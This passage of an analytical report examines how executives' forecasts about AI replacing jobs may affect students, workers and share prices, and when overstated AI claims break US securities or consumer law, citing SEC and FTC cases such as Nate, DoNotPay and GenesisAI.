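Executives' forecasts that AI would soon do programmers' work may have contributed to the fall in computing enrolment, but enrolment figures alone can't separate their effect from that of the job market. American companies were hiring less than half as many software engineers as in 2022, and students could learn that from older friends without hearing forecasts from executives such as Amodei. Computing enrolment had also grown very fast for a decade, and some decline was likely once starting a career became harder. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, researchers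 would need to compare students who had heard them with similar students who hadn't.

The precedents suggest that students should be careful about acting on these claims. Those who avoided computer science in 1987, when Ezra Ben-Kochav saw no future in programming, missed decades of growth. Students who avoid it today could be making the same mistake, or they could be right, since coding agents do far more of the work than the tools of the 1980s did.

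Students' choices may also affect the outcome. If fewer people study computing, companies will have fewer junior engineers to hire in 2030 and more reason to rely on AI. An observer might then conclude that AI had replaced junior engineers, as executives had forecast, even though some potential engineers had chosen other careers because of the forecast.

### Workers

Most Americans fear that people will lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 64% held this fear, the most common one in every state. An index of attitudes to AI, which runs from 0 (entirely negative) to 100, stood at 42 in October 2026, based on answers from more than 7,300 adults. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs, which is roughly what Amodei has been forecasting.

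That resemblance doesn't prove that people got the idea from him. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the Claude users who worried most about displacement included those whose work had sped up the most. They had seen the technology do part of their job, and may have become worried without hearing an executive's prediction. Users early in their careers and those in more exposed occupations also worried more. Their fears match the employment data fairly well, since hiring has weakened specifically for young people in exposed jobs.

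What employers tell their staff seems to matter, though. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes an analysis of AI-related employee reviews that sorted companies by how much their leaders talked about AI and how much the companies had done with it. Where leaders talked about AI more than their companies had put it into practice, 27.5% of the reviews were negative, compared with 12.6% at companies that did a lot of both and 7.2% at those that had done more than their leaders talked about.

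Companies that talked a lot about AI and also bought a lot of software for it had fewer than half as many negative reviews as those that talked a lot but bought little. Employees therefore seem to object mainly to promises that don't match what they see at work. However, poor management could be the real cause, since a chief executive who promises big changes from AI without buying the right software probably disappoints staff in other ways too.

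Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, classified 53% of comments about AI as negative in 2026. This is much higher than the shares in the other analysis, presumably because their methods differ, so figures are comparable only within each analysis. Fear of replacement was the most common complaint, appearing in 20% of critical comments, according to HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Another 14% objected to being forced to use AI, and 13% thought it distracted from the company's main business. Critical reviewers were also six times more likely to mention layoffs. People who post reviews may be angrier than their colleagues, so these numbers are a poor guide to how common such feelings are.

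Some of the anger is directed at chief executives. Cai, an accounting researcher at Columbia Business School, studied how employers and employees responded to generative AI after late 2022. On average, affected employers hired less and looked for more AI skills. Their employees expressed more concern about job security and rated their chief executives and the company's prospects lower. An executive who praises AI to please investors may therefore be losing the confidence of the employees who have to use it.

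### Share prices

Announcing AI layoffs doesn't reliably raise a company's share price. Ma and his colleagues studied the stock market's reaction to such announcements by American listed companies. The average return was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero. Their earlier research found that announcing investment in AI doesn't consistently raise share prices either.

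Executives may believe that layoffs raise share prices because they remember the exceptional cases in which shares rose. Shares in the payments company Block rose more than 20% in the days after it announced layoffs, Tom's Hardware reported. But the shares had already fallen 35% since October, and Block was heavily exposed to Bitcoin, which had lost around half its value in six months. Some of the rise may have been a recovery from a very low price.

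An average near zero could also result from large reactions in opposite directions, such as five companies' share prices rising 10% and five others' falling 10%. Investors may also have expected some of the layoffs, in which case the price would have moved before the announcement.

These results cover companies that use AI, so bold forecasts could still help AI labs raise money. Anthropic became worth more than $1 trillion while its executives were predicting enormous changes. But its quarterly revenue also grew twelvefold in a year, and investors who bought its shares in November could read the accounts. Nobody can say how much of the price reflects Amodei's forecasts and how much reflects sales, because the forecasts and the sales growth came at the same time.

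### Optimistic managers, unhappy staff

In their main study, Ma and his colleagues examined whether a company's productivity correlates with its managers' attitudes to AI or with its employees' attitudes. The sample included more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald interview. They judged managers' attitudes partly from earnings calls, and employees' attitudes from comments about AI among millions of Glassdoor reviews. They calculated productivity from the companies' financial reports.

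Firms whose employees were more positive about AI tended to be more productive, but managers' optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. The researchers also found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment, and that some companies laid people off first to free up money for AI.

Ma concludes that layoffs in the name of AI are "self-defeating". In his view, employees who fear for their jobs stop cooperating with the technology, and the expected gains never arrive. This is plausible, since someone who expects to be replaced has little reason to teach colleagues how to automate the work. But the study found associations, and each of them has other possible explanations:

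- **Unhappy staff and low productivity.** A company that is losing customers will have lower productivity and more worried employees, even if AI has nothing to do with either. Layoffs for any reason also damage morale. Glassdoor found that ratings from current employees at the best-rated companies fell by 0.22 stars in the six months after layoffs and showed no sign of recovery within two years.
- **Optimistic managers and no gain.** Managers are nearly always positive about AI on earnings calls. If almost every company gets a high score for optimism, the scores can't explain much of the difference between productive and unproductive ones. Managers' real opinions might matter more than their public statements.
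- **Investment and job cuts.** Both kinds of announcement have become more common since ChatGPT came out, so their numbers would have risen together even if different companies had made them. Ma thinks the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, and he may be right, given that some companies openly cut jobs to pay for AI.

Ma criticises how executives are managing the change, but he doesn't doubt the technology itself. He told the Miami Herald that he expects "massive" layoffs within five to ten years, with far fewer jobs created than lost, and he advises students to practise using AI even if they protest against it.

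A randomised experiment could separate the effect of executives' claims from the effect of the technology. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, used random assignment in a survey of 2,000 British and American managers to study whether middle managers hold back the adoption of AI. Researchers could use the same method to show a forecast like Amodei's to a random half of a group of managers, then ask all of them about their hiring plans. The technology would be the same for both halves, so any consistent difference in their plans would come from the forecast.

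## When is an overstated AI claim illegal?

In the United States, an overstated AI claim is illegal mainly when someone uses it to sell shares or a product and it misleads buyers about something that matters to them. American authorities have acted against several small companies for this. The forecasts that worry students and workers are almost never illegal, because the executives who make them aren't selling anything to these groups.

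### Selling shares

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, such as shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out a material fact. It applies to small private startups, even those with a single investor, as well as to large public companies such as Google.

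Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. For some claims it can instead use Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires it to prove only carelessness. Shareholders can also sue under Rule 10b-5, often as a group, but they have to prove that the false statement caused their losses.

Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague praise such as "Our AI is revolutionary," which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. A statement such as "Our AI completes 95% of orders without human help" is a claim of fact, not puffery.

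A 1995 US law gives listed companies extra protection for forecasts. Shareholders can't win a lawsuit over a forecast if the company identified it as one and warned of the main things that could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. This "safe harbour" doesn't cover claims about the present, companies that aren't yet listed, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. It also doesn't protect companies from action by the SEC.

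A listed company that publishes an adjusted profit must also give the closest figure under standard accounting rules and itemize the differences between the two. The same applies to an S-1, so in October 2026 the public could see for the first time what Anthropic's "adjusted operating income" left out.

No special rule covers claims about AI. In June 2024 SEC staff said they would check whether companies had a reasonable basis for what they told investors about AI's prospects, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). An SEC advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define what they mean by AI, but neither the recommendation nor the staff statement is binding.

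### Selling products

Consumer law covers what companies tell their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. If the company had no good reason to think the claim was true, the FTC can sometimes act without proving it false.

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it would "replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot was as good as a human lawyer and had no lawyers of its own. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming that it could substitute for a professional unless it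 had evidence.

Mustafa Suleyman's forecast that AI would fully automate most of lawyers' computer work within 18 months sounds much like DoNotPay's promise. But he was talking to a newspaper about the whole profession, while DoNotPay was selling documents that its customers might have used in court.

Most of the other cases involved schemes to make money from online shops. Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars for shops that its "cutting edge" AI would supposedly make profitable, and the FTC estimated their losses at $25 million or more. A later update to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024) reports that by mid-2025 the agency had obtained permanent bans against Ascend and a similar business, Ecommerce Empire Builders. The FTC kept bringing such cases after Donald Trump returned to office, according to the law firm Benesch's *One Year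 In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025).

### Claims, facts and penalties

The SEC brought its first cases about false AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. It found that they had advertised AI that they didn't have or didn't use as they said (SEC, 2024). Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The table lists these cases and later ones. Three of the later cases are still only accusations, as far as public announcements show.

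| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | its AI used clients' data to predict successful companies | it had no such AI | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | "first regulated AI financial advisor" | false | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | its chatbot could replace a lawyer | it had never tested this | $193,000 payment |
| Kubient | its AI stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | it had analysed no actual data | former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
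| GenesisAI | revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 | its product was never commercially viable | founder to pay about $109,000 |
| Nate | its app completed purchases "without human intervention" | people did the work | founder charged, pleaded not guilty |
| SKAEL | its revenue and annual recurring revenue | it misstated both | founder charged |
| iLearningEngines | its customers and revenue | it invented "virtually all" of them | two executives charged |

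Nate is the clearest case of a company accused of passing off human work as automation. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million for an app that was supposed to buy things from any shopping website with one tap. He told investors that AI handled everything except a few "edge cases". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero". Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed this rate. If proven, this would be strong evidence that he knew his claim was false.

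*The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, summarises allegations that Nate's staff also gave investors' orders priority so that the app would seem to work smoothly. Saniger allegedly claimed a "success" rate of 93–97%. That number could have been accurate if "success" meant only that customers got their shoes, but investors would have taken it to describe the AI. A court scheduled a hearing for 5 November 2026. Quinn Emanuel describes this as the first case about AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would help establish how far the law reaches, which settlements leave unclear.

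The GenesisAI case is more relevant to executives' forecasts. The company planned a marketplace for AI products and raised $5.3 million from more than 4,000 people. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), it forecast huge revenue even though the marketplace was still in testing until 2022, and falsely told investors it had a waiting list of customers. The SEC accused the founder only of negligence, so a forecast can break the law even if the forecaster believed it, at least when a company uses it to sell shares and has no reasonable basis for it.

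The two 2026 cases in the table are very different. The GenesisAI founder agreed in August to pay about 2% of what the company had raised. The iLearningEngines executives, charged in April, could face long prison sentences if convicted. Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026) reports ten counts, including securities fraud and running a continuing financial crimes enterprise. According to CFO Dive, prosecutors say the executives used sham contracts, often supposedly worth tens of millions of dollars a year. That would be accounting fraud whether or not the company's AI worked.

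None of the eight companies is a leading AI lab or a technology giant. Large companies may be more careful because they have more lawyers, or they may make claims that are harder to disprove. Small companies also pay small penalties. For comparison, the truck maker Nikola paid $125 million in 2021 after its founder misled investors about its technology, partly with a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving but was rolling downhill.

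The SEC is also bringing fewer cases of all kinds. Its total fell 40%, from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 348 in 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Its leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases and that fraud remains a priority. David Woodcock, the head of enforcement, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, and that "enforcement will be present" where they leave out important information. In *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, Prentice (2026) links this to investors' worries about circular deals between AI companies and their suppliers, but doesn't name any company under examination.

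### Four sentences under the law

Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%. He wasn't making a claim about Anthropic's shares or products, and he said only that this could happen. An investor who relied on the forecast would probably have to show that Amodei didn't believe it or had no basis for it, which would be hard when so many of his employees expect much the same. Zuckerberg's forecast of an AI engineer is a little riskier legally, because he gave it directly to Meta's investors. But Meta is a listed company, so the safe harbour probably protects the forecast from shareholders' lawsuits, and his internal plans suggest that he believed it.

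Pichai told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. The safe harbour for forward-looking statements doesn't apply because the claim was about the present. If Google's own records had shown 10%, he could have been in legal trouble. A shareholder would still have to prove that the difference mattered to investors in a company that earned most of its money from advertising. The difference would probably matter more at a company that sells coding tools. Pichai also didn't say how Google counted, which makes the figure less useful to the public but also much harder to prove false.

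Benioff said that AI had helped Salesforce cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Payroll records could show whether those numbers are right, and a large error would be a serious matter for a listed company that sells the AI. Proving him wrong about AI's role would be much harder. If many of the other 4,000 workers had moved to other teams, his numbers could be accurate and still mislead investors about how well the product worked. If Salesforce used the claim in advertising, it would also need evidence that its AI had done the work.

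A company can choose how to calculate its **run-rate**, but it can't invent sales or mislead investors about what it counted. The closest case in the table is SKAEL, an AI startup that raised over $40 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged* that its founder misled investors about both annual recurring revenue and ordinary revenue. Anthropic's run-rates fit its later accounts, so there is no sign that it did anything similar.

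Newspaper readers could easily misunderstand OpenAI's $70 billion figure from September 2026, because it included the partners' share of sales, which OpenAI normally leaves out. But the investors who received the figure had no reason to complain if OpenAI explained this to them. If it didn't, the missing explanation could be a material omission.

Whether a misleading statement is illegal also depends on which law applies. Anthropic's finance chief said under oath in March 2026 that the company had earned revenue "exceeding $5 billion", when the total by then was probably nearly $8 billion. A literally true statement isn't perjury under American law, even if it misleads. It can still break securities law, so he would have needed to be more careful about the date if he had used that sentence to sell shares.

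### What changes before a listing

A company generally may not offer its shares to the public until it publicly files its registration document. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so publicity that raises interest in the company can count as an offer. A company that breaks this rule may have to delay its IPO, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

Anthropic had announced several revenue run-rates in the first half of 2026, but its June notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 didn't mention revenue, growth or Claude. In the seven-sentence notice, Anthropic wrote that the filing "gives us the option to go public", that the offering would depend on market conditions, and that it had not yet set the price or number of shares. The notice cited Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering without the announcement counting as an offer, if it is limited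 to a short list of basic facts.

Anthropic issued its warning of mass unemployment and published its survey of employees' expectations in the months before the share sale. General comments about the economy usually don't count as offering shares. Companies are also allowed to sound out large professional investors in private, which is probably how some investors learned in August that Anthropic had made an adjusted profit.

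The S-1 carries much more legal risk than an interview. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company over a materially false statement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they checked it with reasonable care. When Amodei told Benioff in October 2025 that his 90% forecast was "absolutely true" at Anthropic, he could qualify it a moment later. A similar figure in the S-1 had to satisfy lawyers, bankers and directors who might have to pay if it was wrong.

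Now that Anthropic is listed, its forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour, which gives Amodei more legal protection from shareholders when he predicts the company's future. But he has to be more careful when he describes its current state, because millions of people can trade on what he says.

### Influential claims that no rule reaches

A student who gave up computer science because of Amodei's forecasts bought nothing from Anthropic, so neither securities law nor consumer law gives her a claim. The same is true of a worker who took a lower-paid job because he thought his own would disappear. Either could lose much more than the average GenesisAI investor, who put in about $1,300.

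Employers can also generally blame AI for layoffs without having to prove it to the people they dismiss. An exaggerated explanation could be illegal if it misled investors about the business, and a few union contracts give workers some rights when AI replaces them. Outside those cases, no regulator checks the employer statements that Challenger uses for its monthly count.

Newspapers often get influential numbers, such as the labs' revenue figures, from unnamed people, who may have an interest in the share price or may have misread a document. A lab can decline to comment, and usually has no duty to correct a rumour it didn't start.

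Extending the law to sincere forecasts about the economy would be difficult and probably unwise. The US Constitution strongly protects opinions on public questions, including wrong ones. A rule strict enough to punish Amodei if unemployment stays low would also discourage executives from warning about risks they expect. Nobody could enforce it until the forecast's deadline had passed.
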